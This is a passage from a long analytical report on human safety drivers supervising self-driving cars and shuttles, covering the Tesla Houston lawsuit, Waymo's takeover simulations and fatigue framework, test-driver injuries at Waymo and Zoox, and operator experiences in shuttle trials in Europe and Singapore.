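At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025, one of the Houston cars was in a crash and its operator phoned Medrano. He alleges that he was so exhausted that he took the call while asleep, laughed, and gave her unsafe advice. She stayed at the scene for an hour, and he alleges that an impaired stranger approached her there. Tesla fired him on 1 May, and he says the Autopilot director blamed him for not delegating.

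Press reports contradict one another on several points that matter for safety drivers:

- Kenney (2026), in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*, describes the operators as remote. They rode in the cars, according to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*. The mistake may come from the complaint's phrase "remote fleet managers", quoted in CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026), which seems to refer to people in Medrano's position.
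- Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* says the test drivers worked 60 to 80 hours a week, whereas Pulzo says this of Medrano. Pulzo's version is more likely, because CleanTechnica reports that the operators worked eight-hour shifts.
- Electrek says the car hit a member of the public in the March crash, but Kenney says another vehicle sideswiped the car. None of these reports says whether the operator tried to take over, so the crash is not evidence about late takeovers.

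Medrano's operators were testing FSD, although several headlines also call the cars robotaxis. He had left before Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, and the company didn't open its Houston service until April 2026.

### How much the lawsuit adds

SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* reports that the lawsuit alleges Tesla trained operators to wait until the last possible moment to take over so that it could gather data. CleanTechnica traces this allegation to people who had spoken to Business Insider. If the complaint only repeats what they said, it does not independently support the Project Rodeo report. The manager's own first-hand account would be important support, because someone who rode with operators and checked their clips should know what Tesla had taught them.

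The allegation about staffing is more clearly Medrano's own, but it too comes from one side of an employment dispute. He is representing himself, works for a competitor, and wants damages and his job back. CleanTechnica finds his account of the phone call bizarre and asks who would admit that in court. The admission makes him look bad as a manager, which might make it more believable, but it also supports his claim that the workload had exhausted him.

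According to Electrek, the complaint calls the ratio of 15 to 1 a "mandated" safety baseline. About one lead for every 15 drivers sounds more like a planning guideline, and a company that exceeds its own guideline hasn't necessarily broken a safety rule. Still, 38 drivers is two and a half times that number, which is a large excess even for a rough guideline. Medrano also alleges that after firing him Tesla promoted one of his subordinates and brought in two more leads from Dallas, which would mean about 13 drivers per lead. If he is right, Tesla seems to have decided that one lead was too few, though the two from Dallas may only have come to help a new manager settle in.

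Tesla did not respond to The Independent or Electrek. The court scheduled an initial pretrial conference for 19 November 2026, where Kenney says the judge and lawyers would discuss the next steps. Such a conference would not normally establish whether Medrano's allegations are true.

### What one manager can check

If the 38 operators were evenly spread over three shifts, about 13 were at work at any time, so the ratio of 38 to 1 overstates how many cars one manager had on the road at once. Covering all the hours would have been harder, because a manager who works 60 to 80 of the 168 hours in a week is on duty only 36% to 48% of the time. For the rest of the week, an operator in trouble would have had to phone a manager who was off duty.

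Medrano's duties included checking clips of the operators' driving, riding along with them every week and handling incidents. He alleges that much of this work didn't get done, which is believable given how little time a manager would have for each operator. For example, a manager with time for seven ride-alongs and 20 hours of video review a week could ride with each of 15 operators about every two weeks and spend 80 minutes a week reviewing each one's clips. With 38 operators, each would wait more than five weeks for a ride-along and get about 32 minutes of review a week.

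This could affect takeovers because drivers don't easily notice when they leave too small a margin. A driver who aims for a one-second margin and succeeds sees only that nothing happened, and after fifty successes may start to wait a little longer. In the earlier example, cutting the margin to half a second makes late takeovers about seven times as common, but the driver may still go weeks without one. A manager who watches the clips can see how close the car came and tell the driver to act sooner. Uber's managers rarely made such checks.

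Fewer checks by managers may not always lead drivers to take over later. A manager who wants more data might use the same clips to criticise drivers for taking over too early. If Tesla did train its Houston operators to hold back, some of them may have taken over sooner when nobody was watching. The more predictable result of having too few managers is that each driver settles on their own safety margin, and some of those margins will be too small.

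Slow help after a crash can affect later takeovers. Someone has to decide whether the car should stay on the road, whether the operator is fit to continue, and whether to warn the next shift about a fault. If the manager is asleep, the next operator may encounter the same fault without warning.

### Safety operators in the robotaxis

Tesla opened a limited robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety operators in the cars and removed them in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Removing them probably took longer than this suggests, since *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported on 20 August that progress had been slow and that the Austin fleet now appeared to be fully autonomous.

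By November 2026, Tesla was running three arrangements. In the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers still supervised the cars because of California's rules (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). In Dallas, unsupervised Model Y cars had been carrying passengers since April (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). Tesla also ran the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas.

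A supervisor's seat and controls limit how they can take over. A person in the driver's seat can brake, accelerate or steer. Someone in the front passenger seat can't reach the pedals, and may be able to do little more than tell the car to stop. In a Cybercab, nobody on board can steer, however alert they are.

If the car brakes gently in response to a stop command, "the last possible moment" to intervene comes much earlier for a supervisor who can only give that command than for a driver with a brake pedal. In the earlier example, a driver who braked hard from 40 mph needed about 50 m to stop. Suppose a passenger reacts just as fast but the stop command slows the car at only 3 m/s². The car covers 27 m before it starts to slow and another 17.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 53 m while slowing, a total of about 80 m. The passenger would have to act 1.7 seconds before the driver to stop in the same place.

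Stopping is sometimes the wrong response. SlashGear mentions incidents in which FSD drove onto active train tracks. A supervisor who can only stop the car might leave it on the tracks when a driver could have accelerated clear. The Chinese safety drivers who sometimes had to accelerate to avoid being hit from behind could not have done so from the passenger seat.

### Testing whether late takeovers cause crashes

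Public crash figures don't show whether Tesla's alleged practice made its tests more dangerous. The Next Web says that the company's Austin robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers. Even if that is right, the robotaxis are a different operation from the test fleet, and their crash rate depends on both the software and the actions of the people on board. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla said in September that its robotaxis had covered more than a million unsupervised miles, but those miles don't help answer the question because no safety operator was on board to take over late.

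Comparing critical intervention drivers with other test drivers would be better, but still misleading if Tesla sent the critical intervention drivers to more dangerous places. A fairer test would be to randomly assign drivers either to wait or to take over at the first doubt, as in the experiment suggested earlier, and to count any crashes caused by needless braking.

Such a trial would need a lot of driving. Suppose there is one crash per 100,000 miles when drivers take over early and two when they take over late. After a million miles under each instruction, Tesla would expect 10 crashes with early takeovers and 20 with late ones. Chance alone could produce a difference that large, so the trial might not show that waiting had doubled the risk.

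Engineers could get an answer sooner from the recordings of successful takeovers. For each one, they could calculate how much time the driver had left before a collision became unavoidable. If critical intervention drivers usually had two seconds to spare, the practice would be much safer than it sounds, but if they often had less than half a second, it would be dangerous even if no one had crashed yet. For the crashes that did happen, engineers could use a simulation to test whether taking over one second earlier would have prevented them.

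Tesla could do this analysis with its own clips. Those clips may never reach court in Medrano's lawsuit, because the main dispute is why the company fired him.

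## Fatigue, injuries and the review of takeovers at Waymo and Zoox

Waymo has published an analysis of its own takeovers, which estimated what would have happened if the safety drivers had not intervened. Unlike the check suggested for Tesla, it didn't measure how much time the drivers had left. Schwall and colleagues examined the disengagements in 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove autonomously around Phoenix in 2019 with a safety driver at the wheel. They also included 65,000 miles driven with nobody behind the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

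### Contacts on the road and in simulation

The cars came into contact with something 20 times, including light touches such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. Another 27 disengagements ended without contact on the road, but the simulation showed contact without the takeover. In two of the 20 real contacts, the driver had taken over beforehand, and the simulation showed a somewhat worse collision without the takeover. The researchers counted those two by their simulated outcomes, which makes 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

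| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, between crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

One of the rear-end contacts happened with nobody behind the wheel. Excluding that one, the cars with safety drivers had 19 real contacts, and would have had 46 in simulation if the drivers had never intervened. On those figures, the drivers prevented 27 contacts, or 59%. Waymo estimated that none of the 46 would have caused life-threatening injuries. Seven, five of them simulated, were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

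Takeovers helped much more with some collisions than with others. In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, usually while it was stopped or slowing down, and a safety driver can do little about that. Of the 15 angled collisions, only one happened on the road, and the other 14 were simulated. In four of the simulated collisions, another vehicle tried to pass the Waymo car on the right as it slowed for a right turn with its signal on. The safety driver took over each time on the road, but in the simulation, without the takeover, the Waymo car turned into the other vehicle.

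The results also imply that there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average, since 29 led to simulated contact and more than 99.9% did not. Most were routine, and drivers disengaged more than 1,000 times, on average, for each simulated contact. Without the replays, safety drivers would rarely find out which of their takeovers had prevented contact.

### Assumptions about other people

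Replays can make up for an early takeover only if the simulated car behaves like the real one. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company checks this on closed courses, for example by comparing the real and simulated cars under the same braking. Waymo can repeat these tests, but it can't rerun an encounter on a public road to see what another driver would have done without the takeover.

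Waymo models other people's reactions using data from real collisions and near-collisions. In these models, a person starts to brake or swerve after something violates their expectations, and does so no harder than a human driver could. For simplicity, the published results use models that always give the same reaction to the same situation.

That simplification can hide collisions. Suppose the test car and the car behind it are both going 40 mph, 27 m apart. If both brake equally hard, the second car hits the first only if its driver starts braking more than 1.5 seconds later. A modelled driver who always reacts in 1.2 seconds never hits it. If one in ten real drivers would need longer than 1.5 seconds, simulating 100 takeovers in this situation should produce about ten collisions, but it would produce none. (The reaction times are invented.) If the modelled driver were slightly too slow,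 the simulation would produce too many collisions. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be wrong in both directions, and suggest estimating the probability of a collision instead of giving a yes or no.

In one case, the researchers did not assume that the other road user was alert. Late one night, a vehicle came towards a Waymo car in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a complete stop, but the other vehicle still hit it at 29 mph because the researchers assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. This assumption seems sensible, and it counts against the company's own software. But if the researchers had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might not have produced a collision.

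Early takeovers probably lose some information, because the simulation has to predict a longer period. After a takeover, the sensors also record the street from where the driver has taken the car, not from where the software would have driven it. This matters little if the driver brakes in the same lane, but more if the driver changes lanes.

### The takeover in Mountain View

A takeover can also cause a collision, as happened in Mountain View, California, on 19 October 2018. Waymo reported the crash to the California DMV in a *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018). At 7:16 a.m., one of its minivans was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes on El Camino Real. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car on the left began to move into the minivan's lane to get around the truck. The safety driver took control "out of an abundance of caution"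 and started to move into the right lane.

A motorcyclist riding behind the minivan at about 28 mph had just moved into that lane to overtake. The minivan's right rear corner and the motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital with injuries.

John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive at the time, discussed the crash in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018). He wrote that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist and had reacted quickly to one expected collision but contributed to another. He also said that the software had been tracking the car and the motorcycle and had correctly predicted what they would do. In Waymo's simulation, the minivan slowed, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided a collision.

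This is plausible, since slowing from 21 mph is not difficult and the software could watch behind the minivan while the driver watched the car on the left. However, the simulation is Waymo's own, and TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* points out that Waymo released no data to support it. The simulation also has to assume what the driver on the left would have done if the minivan had stayed in the middle lane. Government Technology's headline, *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*, claims more than the evidence supports. The safety driver's lane change contributed to the crash, but this doesn't show whether the software would have prevented it.

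The driver made two decisions, to take over and to change lanes, and the second was the more dangerous. The earlier rule can include this risk. With s again as the chance that a takeover prevents the feared crash, let h be the chance that it causes another, equally serious one. Ignoring the cost of a needless takeover, the driver should act when

p × s > h, which is the same as p > h / s.

In a hypothetical case, braking prevents the feared crash 80% of the time and causes a new one 0.1% of the time. The driver should brake if the chance of the feared crash exceeds 0.125%. If a hurried lane change works 90% of the time but causes a crash 2% of the time, the threshold is 2.2%, nearly 18 times as high. This difference shows why drivers who are told to take over at the first doubt also need to be told how to do it. A slight doubt may justify slowing down, but not swerving into a lane the driver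 hasn't checked.

### Google employees asleep at the wheel

Schwall and colleagues expect Waymo's safety drivers to avoid collisions better than ordinary motorists because they have good driving records and extra training and can focus fully on monitoring. However, the company's first experiments with human supervisors showed that people may not stay fully focused on this task.

Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues (2022), in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, describe tests from 2012 and 2013, when Waymo was still a Google project. Google lent cars that steered and kept their speed on freeways to employees who were not involved in developing the system. The employees had two hours of training, and knew that the system was experimental, that they had to supervise it and that cameras were filming them. Some still used their phones or other devices extensively, and some fell asleep for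 long periods. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point.

Careless behaviour appeared in 11% of drives shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of those longer than 30 minutes. Longer drives allow more time for a lapse, but that probably explains only part of the increase. If the short drives averaged ten minutes and lapses were equally likely at any moment, a drive would have to last about an hour and a half to have a 66% chance of including one. Unless the longer drives were typically that long, people became more careless as they went on, as the vigilance decrement would predict.

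Waymo responded by giving up on cars that depend on a human supervisor and developing a Level 4 system instead. But it still needed people to supervise the cars during testing.

### Surveys and breaks

In its 2022 framework, Waymo proposes 20 countermeasures to keep safety drivers alert, including education, fatigue reports, monitoring during the drive, alerts and activities that keep the driver engaged, and schedule adjustments. Waymo calls its safety drivers autonomous specialists. According to Favaro and colleagues, a "transportation partner" employs them and decides on their shifts and rest periods with advice from Waymo.

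When drivers start or resume supervising a car, they fill in a short survey about how sleepy they have felt in the last five minutes, on a nine-point scale from extremely alert to extremely sleepy. Under the framework, a driver who scores 6, which means some signs of sleepiness, should consider an extra break, but the decision is theirs. After the break they answer the survey again, and a supervisor may contact them if it hasn't helped. Drivers can also take an extra break at a lower score.

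Favaro and colleagues recognise that self-assessment can miss fatigue, because people's vigilance can decline well before they notice that they are sleepy. An honest driver may therefore report a 3 and still respond slowly. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), a study of 20 people in a Ford simulator, cites earlier research in which monotonous automated driving produced signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes. A survey at the start of a drive can't detect fatigue that develops later, so the framework also includes monitoring by people and cameras during the drive.

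Breaks relieve some kinds of fatigue better than others. A driver worn out by an hour of monotonous watching may recover over a short walk, but one who slept for three hours will still be short of sleep afterwards. The two kinds can add up, so a drive that is manageable after a good night's sleep may be too much after a bad one. Favaro told Axios, in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* (2022), that more coffee was not the answer.

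Drivers may also hesitate to report fatigue. The framework tells employers not to use the survey to measure performance. But it also recommends reassessing drivers with frequent or severe fatigue before they work alone, and treats fatigue on the job as a possible sign that the driver didn't prepare properly for the shift. Both measures are reasonable for safety, but they give a driver who wants to work alone a reason to report a 5 instead of a 6. The Synergist's *Deciphering Fatigue Risk Management Systems* calls non-punitive reporting fundamental to such programmes, and drivers may see reassessment as a punishment even if their employer does not.

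### Limits of a second safety driver

Waymo found that a second person in the car helped less against fatigue than one might expect. The second specialist sits beside the driver, facing forward, and can't see the driver's face clearly. They may be busy with other work or become drowsy themselves. In listening sessions, drivers said they were proud of not looking tired in front of a colleague and reluctant to report one they liked. They also tended to time their extra breaks to suit the other person. Some stopped paying attention to their own fatigue because they assumed their partner would notice it.

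These observations explain how a second person can fail, but not how often. Waymo also had a reason to welcome the finding, since its programme lets one person supervise some software versions alone, which is cheaper. Still, Favaro and colleagues do not claim that one person is as safe as two. They recommend that new drivers start with a partner and that crews of either size have other protection against fatigue. The finding also concerns sleepiness more than deliberate distraction of the kind seen in Tempe. A partner would notice such distraction more easily than sleepiness.

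Some industry guidance suggests that test drivers of late-stage prototypes may not need as much specialised training as those testing early ones. In their framework, Favaro and colleagues caution against applying this reasoning to fatigue, because a car that makes fewer mistakes gives its driver less to do.

Favaro and colleagues say that Waymo's more than ten years of experience on the road show the framework to be valid and useful, but this is the company's judgement of its own programme. *Managing Fatigue for the Fleet Safety Professional* (2022), a guide by the employers' road-safety network NETS, provides some outside support. It reports that members with fatigue programmes have lower crash rates. But those fleets were not testing automated cars, and companies that manage fatigue well probably also maintain their vehicles and train their drivers well. Better evidence would come from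 comparing how often cameras found drivers drowsy, and how quickly those drivers took over, before and after Waymo introduced each measure.

### Injuries in 2024 and 2025

In August 2026, TechCrunch published an analysis of injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Waymo's driving contractor had reported 16 injuries to safety drivers in 2024 and 2025, and Zoox, a robotaxi developer owned by Amazon, had reported up to eight, according to Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026). These figures add up to at most 24, which contradicts the "over 24" in the headline.

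The injuries included whiplash, back pain and sprains. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that hard braking or sudden changes of direction caused many of them, though some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* identifies the contractor as Transdev and reports that one driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked without explanation.

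Transdev reported 11 of its injuries in 2025. If the total of 16 covers both years, five happened in 2024, so the number more than doubled. Gizmodo attributes the rise to expansion into new cities, which meant more test driving. Without the number of miles or hours, nobody can tell from these counts whether the work became more dangerous for each driver. If test driving tripled, for example, the injury rate fell. The rise could also be due to chance. If drivers had worked the same hours at the same risk in both years, 16 injuries would still split 11 to five or more unevenly about one time in five.

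For the same reason, the figures don't show that Zoox's cars were safer to test than Waymo's. Zoox might have had half as many injuries in a tenth as much driving or in the same amount. The records also depend on drivers reporting their injuries and employers recording them, so a company that encourages reporting can look worse than one that doesn't. The published summaries leave out whether the drivers had tried to take over before they were hurt.

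### Zoox's sudden braking

The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in May 2024 after motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. The Chinese outlet 快科技 (2026) reports that both vehicles were Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's technology and that the motorcyclists were hurt. In March 2025, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to correct how they braked. NHTSA later closed the investigation after accepting that a software update had solved the problem.

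Some of Zoox's safety drivers disagreed, telling TechCrunch that the Highlanders were still braking too hard and injuring people in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. They said the hard braking could happen at almost any speed when the system wrongly detected something. The drivers and the regulator could both be right. The update may have fixed the fault that NHTSA investigated without ending all needless braking, or newer test software may have brought the problem back.

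Once a car brakes hard, it is too late for a takeover to do much to protect the driver. Under the limit Uber adopted after the Tempe crash on how quickly braking could increase, a car would reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in about a third of a second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react is thrown forward long before pressing the accelerator. Safety drivers can protect themselves only by taking over beforehand, at places where they expect the car to brake unnecessarily.

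### How false braking may affect takeovers

The injury records show that some drivers were hurt, but not how the jolts affected their supervision of the car afterwards. The following effects are therefore inferences from research on trust and from the nature of the task.

False braking might make drivers slower to recognise that the car has missed something, although it could also teach them that the car makes mistakes of every kind. A Zoox driver with a sore neck has learnt that the car reacts too readily. As the car approaches a stopped van, this driver may be especially confident that it will brake, and may prepare for the jolt instead of reaching for the pedal. Repeated false braking should make drivers trust the car less, and on Volvo's test track the drivers with little trust steered earlier and none of them crashed. But those drivers doubted that the car would react to the object,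 whereas the Zoox driver may expect it to.

Drivers might also get into the habit of overriding the brakes. Suppose that 95 of every 100 hard stops are unnecessary. A driver who presses the accelerator each time is right 95 times and speeds up towards a real hazard five times. The habit would feel justified because the car would nearly always have been wrong to brake. It would be especially dangerous when the car had detected something that the driver had not, such as a cyclist behind a parked lorry.

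A third possibility is that drivers take over before the places where the car usually brakes for no reason. That protects their necks and the people behind them, but the engineers then see the fault less often on the road. Counterfactual simulation should be able to recover much of what they miss, because it only has to predict whether the software would have braked, not how somebody else would have reacted. A company with good simulation can let its drivers avoid the jolts. If it criticises them for needless takeovers instead, they have to risk either an injury or a reprimand.

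### Drivers who work for a contractor

Contract employment divides responsibility for drivers' safety between Waymo and Transdev. Waymo writes the braking software and recommends how to manage fatigue. Transdev employs and supervises the drivers and reports their injuries, so injury figures for Waymo's own employees exclude these drivers.

A complaint about braking therefore has to pass from a driver to a supervisor at one company and then to an engineer at another, which gives it another chance to get lost. The arrangement could also make drivers more cautious about complaining, if they worry that their employer doesn't want to annoy an important customer.

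However, a separate employer may have reasons to take injuries seriously. When a driver is off work for 150 days, Transdev has to find cover. It may also have more experience of running a fleet safely than a software company. Waymo also encourages drivers to raise concerns and give feedback on the fatigue programme. The available evidence doesn't show whether Transdev's drivers report fewer problems than they would as Waymo employees, or take over at different times.

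The terms of the contract could matter more than which company employs the drivers. If Waymo pays Transdev by the automated mile, for instance, Transdev loses money whenever a driver takes over or stops to rest, which gives it an incentive to discourage both. Paying by the hour, including breaks, would remove that incentive.

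## Safety drivers in public shuttle and bus trials

In a public trial, the safety driver looks after passengers, keeps to a timetable and represents a project that its sponsors want people to like. Some vehicles are small electric shuttles without a steering wheel or pedals, so the safety driver takes over with a hand-held controller.

### The shuttle collision in Las Vegas

On 8 November 2017, the day a Navya shuttle began carrying the public around a 0.6-mile loop in central Las Vegas, a delivery truck backed into an alley across its path. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* reports that the shuttle detected the truck from 45 metres away and stopped about 3 metres short of it, as programmed. The safety driver, whom the project called an attendant, pressed an emergency stop button just before the shuttle came to rest. The attendant and the seven passengers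 waved, and he struck the window with his palm, but the truck kept coming and its front tyre hit the shuttle 11 seconds after it had stopped. Nobody was hurt.

The emergency button could only stop the shuttle, which was already stopping. To sound the horn or move out of the way, the attendant needed the controller, which was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin. He didn't fetch it, and told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. This matched the policy of Keolis, which ran the shuttle. Its attendants used the controller for planned manoeuvres, such as loading the shuttle onto a tow truck or steering around a parked vehicle.

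When Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it told the federal regulator that trained drivers would always be in a position to take control if needed. The NTSB named the truck driver's reversing, and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away, as the probable cause of the collision. The attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency, which the NTSB listed as a contributing factor. Keolis then told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

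The shuttle's sensors and brakes worked as intended, and city officials said that day that it "did what it was supposed to do" (Fortune, 2017). Most drivers, however, would have used the horn. The attendant could have sounded it almost at once if he had been holding the controller. He might not have had time to reverse, because he would first have had to change modes and check the street behind. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the sponsors discouraged takeovers for the sake of the demonstration. The company had not planned for an emergency in which stopping was the wrong response.

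### Taking over to spare the passengers

The best direct evidence on how passengers affect takeovers comes from a trial near Didcot in England of a minibus with a normal driver's seat and controls. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed all six safety drivers, who were experienced bus drivers, once during each of the trial's two services. The first service ran for five weeks in early 2023 on a 12-minute circuit of a business park with a 20 mph limit. The second ran for seven weeks that summer on a 10 km round trip to the railway station, at up to 40 mph.

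The trainer told the drivers, "if in doubt, take back control". At first they were often in doubt. One was scared by how quickly the bus accelerated to 20 mph, and others thought it ran too close to the kerb or too far out on left turns. Three of the six said that in the first service they took back control two to four times per circuit (10 to 20 times an hour), not counting roadworks and places where they always had to drive manually. One driver said that by the second service the bus failed to cope only once or twice per trip (roughly two or three times an hour).

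That second figure leaves out another kind of takeover. The drivers had learnt where the bus tended to brake sharply, and when they had passengers they took over before reaching those places. "I don't want to make them uncomfortable," one said. They also took over in heavy traffic to avoid holding up other vehicles, and to keep to the timetable. When the bus was empty or traffic was light, they let it drive almost the whole route. UWE Bristol's *The MultiCAV Autonomous Bus Services* reports that the researchers had not expected this.

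The takeover rule from earlier can include the passengers' comfort. Let q be the chance that the bus brakes harshly for no good reason, and C_b the cost of that to the driver, such as a complaint or a passenger's fall. Taking over is the cheaper choice when

p × C_m + q × C_b > (1 − p) × C_f.

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a missed takeover carries a loss of 99 and a takeover without danger a loss of 1, and that the bus brakes harshly at a certain junction half the time. If the bus is empty, harsh braking may carry a loss of only 0.5, and the driver takes over when the chance of danger exceeds 0.75%. If passengers raise that loss to 3, the expected loss from not taking over is at least 1.5, so the driver takes over even when there is no danger. A driver who trusts the bus completely can therefore still have good reason to take over.

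In *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic*, Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021) studied video from four shuttle trials in Norway. The shuttles often stopped hard when someone was merely near their path, and one reacted to a bird. To avoid these stops, the safety drivers in a residential part of the town of Ski began taking over whenever they saw a pedestrian ahead.

When drivers take over out of consideration for others, they distort the test. The shuttle is tested less around pedestrians, whom it most needs to handle well, and the Didcot bus drove itself least when it was full and the roads were busy. A high proportion of automated driving on quiet trips is therefore weak evidence of how the bus would manage in a normal rush hour. Asking drivers to record whether they took over for safety, comfort or delay would help engineers allow for this distortion.

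### Standing all day in Hamburg

For *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator* (2024), Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl observed 32 rides and counted interventions directly instead of relying on drivers' memories. The rides were part of three shuttle trials in and around Hamburg, Germany, where the top speed was 18 or 25 km/h.

| Trial | Route | Period | Manual interventions per hour | Time in manual mode | Mental effort, 0 to 150 |
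|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAT, Hamburg HafenCity | 1.8 km loop | October 2020 to December 2021 | 6.4 | 18% | 79 |
| RealLabHH, Hamburg Bergedorf | On demand | July 2020 to December 2021 | 30.0 | 6% | 55 |
| TaBuLa, Lauenburg | Fixed loop in the old town | October 2019 to November 2021 | 22.7 | 12% | 55 |

HEAT had the fewest interventions but the most manual driving. If all the manual driving came from these interventions, they lasted on average about 100 seconds at HEAT, 20 seconds in Lauenburg and 8 seconds in Bergedorf. HEAT's drivers typically had to steer around badly parked vehicles, while those in Bergedorf often only had to confirm that the shuttle could proceed at a junction or after it had braked. Some of the interventions may therefore not be takeovers in the sense used here, and the hourly counts are a poor guide to which shuttle drove best. Only 7% to 15% of the interventions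 were time-critical, and the average safety rating in each trial was below 2 on a scale from 1 (not critical) to 5.

Schrank and colleagues also interviewed nine of the drivers, three from each trial. They complained mainly about the workplace. Of 41 comments about posture and the layout of the controls, 40 were negative. Drivers in Bergedorf and Lauenburg had to stand throughout, and one said his legs hurt. Sitting down would have blocked part of his view of the traffic. Another kept turning between controls that faced different ways, and thought this was also a safety problem. A third wanted more breaks because the possibility of having to intervene at any moment was constantly stressful.

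The drivers had poor workplaces partly because developers expected to need them only for a short time. The projects added the controls to vehicles that manufacturers had designed to run without an operator on board. Progress was slower than expected, and the temporary arrangement stayed. The interviews don't show whether sore legs or badly placed screens delayed any takeovers, but a driver facing the wrong way will need longer to notice a hazard.

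### Hard braking and where drivers look

Standing also makes hard braking more dangerous. *Lessons learned from setting up a demonstration site with autonomous shuttle operation* (Anund, Ludovic and colleagues, 2022) describes shuttle trials in Brussels, Linköping and Turin. Hard braking injured safety drivers at two of the sites. Drivers holding the controller couldn't hold on to anything else, so one site fitted an extendable arm to steady them. The shuttles' laser sensors could register fog as a wall, and dust, leaves and snowbanks as obstacles. The manufacturers didn't tell the operators why a shuttle had braked, which made it hard to prevent it from happening again.

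Anund and colleagues explain that permit requirements led manufacturers to put the safety of people outside the shuttle ahead of the safety of those inside. That may well be the right priority at shuttle speeds, since a pedestrian risks worse injury than a seated passenger, but it leaves the safety driver to protect passengers from hard braking.

In Linköping, Sweden, the effort to do so may have taken drivers' eyes off the road. Two or three shuttles have run there since March 2020, on a route that later grew from 2.1 to 3.7 km. For *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) fitted the site's eight safety drivers with eye-tracking glasses for the first and last hours of a shift. Where the researchers judged a look necessary, the drivers failed to look left 21% of the time, right 38% and behind 58%.

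The safety drivers focused much of their attention on a screen showing what the shuttle had detected, which let them anticipate hard braking and slow down manually first. But the screen doesn't show hazards the shuttle has missed, which are the ones for which a safety driver is most needed. The eye-tracking glasses can't record what drivers saw in their peripheral vision, so the percentages probably overstate what they missed.

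Over two months in 2023, the same drivers rated themselves sleepy before or after only about 1% of their shifts, even though 27% of the shifts followed less than six hours' sleep. Ahlström and colleagues call these results a best case, because the drivers could take short breaks when they needed to and their employer had picked them for their health and dedication. The Didcot drivers also reported no trouble concentrating, and found the work less tiring than a normal bus shift. Drivers can evidently feel alert and still not look behind the vehicle, which is another reason to be cautious about the Chinese road-test drivers who said their attention never slipped.

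Ahlström and colleagues did not record how many times safety drivers took over, but they mention incidents at other times in which a shuttle ran a red light or hit an obstacle hard enough to dislodge its sensors. In some of these cases, the safety driver evidently failed to step in.

### A second person for the passengers

Passengers can also delay a takeover by distracting the driver. Anund and colleagues list involvement with passengers as a cause of inattention that distinguishes the job from driving an ordinary bus, where the driver usually sits apart from them. They don't measure how much a conversation slows the driver's response.

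Before the launch, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the CAVForth project in Scotland would run full-size buses every 30 minutes between a park-and-ride site in Fife and Edinburgh Park, at up to 80 km/h. ITPro's *Meet the CAVForth project* describes a crew of two professional drivers. One sat at the wheel while the other, called the captain, took tickets and answered passengers' questions. They swapped roles to relieve the monotony.

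The Didcot minibus used the same developer's automated driving system and some of CAVForth's training material. It also mostly carried two safety drivers, who swapped every hour or two. By the second service, which ran in summer, most felt confident enough to work without a colleague, and the bus company agreed to let them choose. Confidence in the bus is a weak reason to remove the second driver, whose job includes talking to passengers. The summer service carried many more passengers than the first, so a driver working alone would have had more interruptions on a harder route.

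### Hands in the lap in Punggol

Singapore's trials in Punggol, a residential district, use cars with a safety driver in the driver's seat. Grab opened rides to the public in April 2026 with vehicles from the Chinese developer WeRide, and the taxi company ComfortDelGro followed in June with Pony.ai. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions*, published that September, features a safety driver from each company. Both gave their names and still worked for the companies, so they were unlikely to criticise them.

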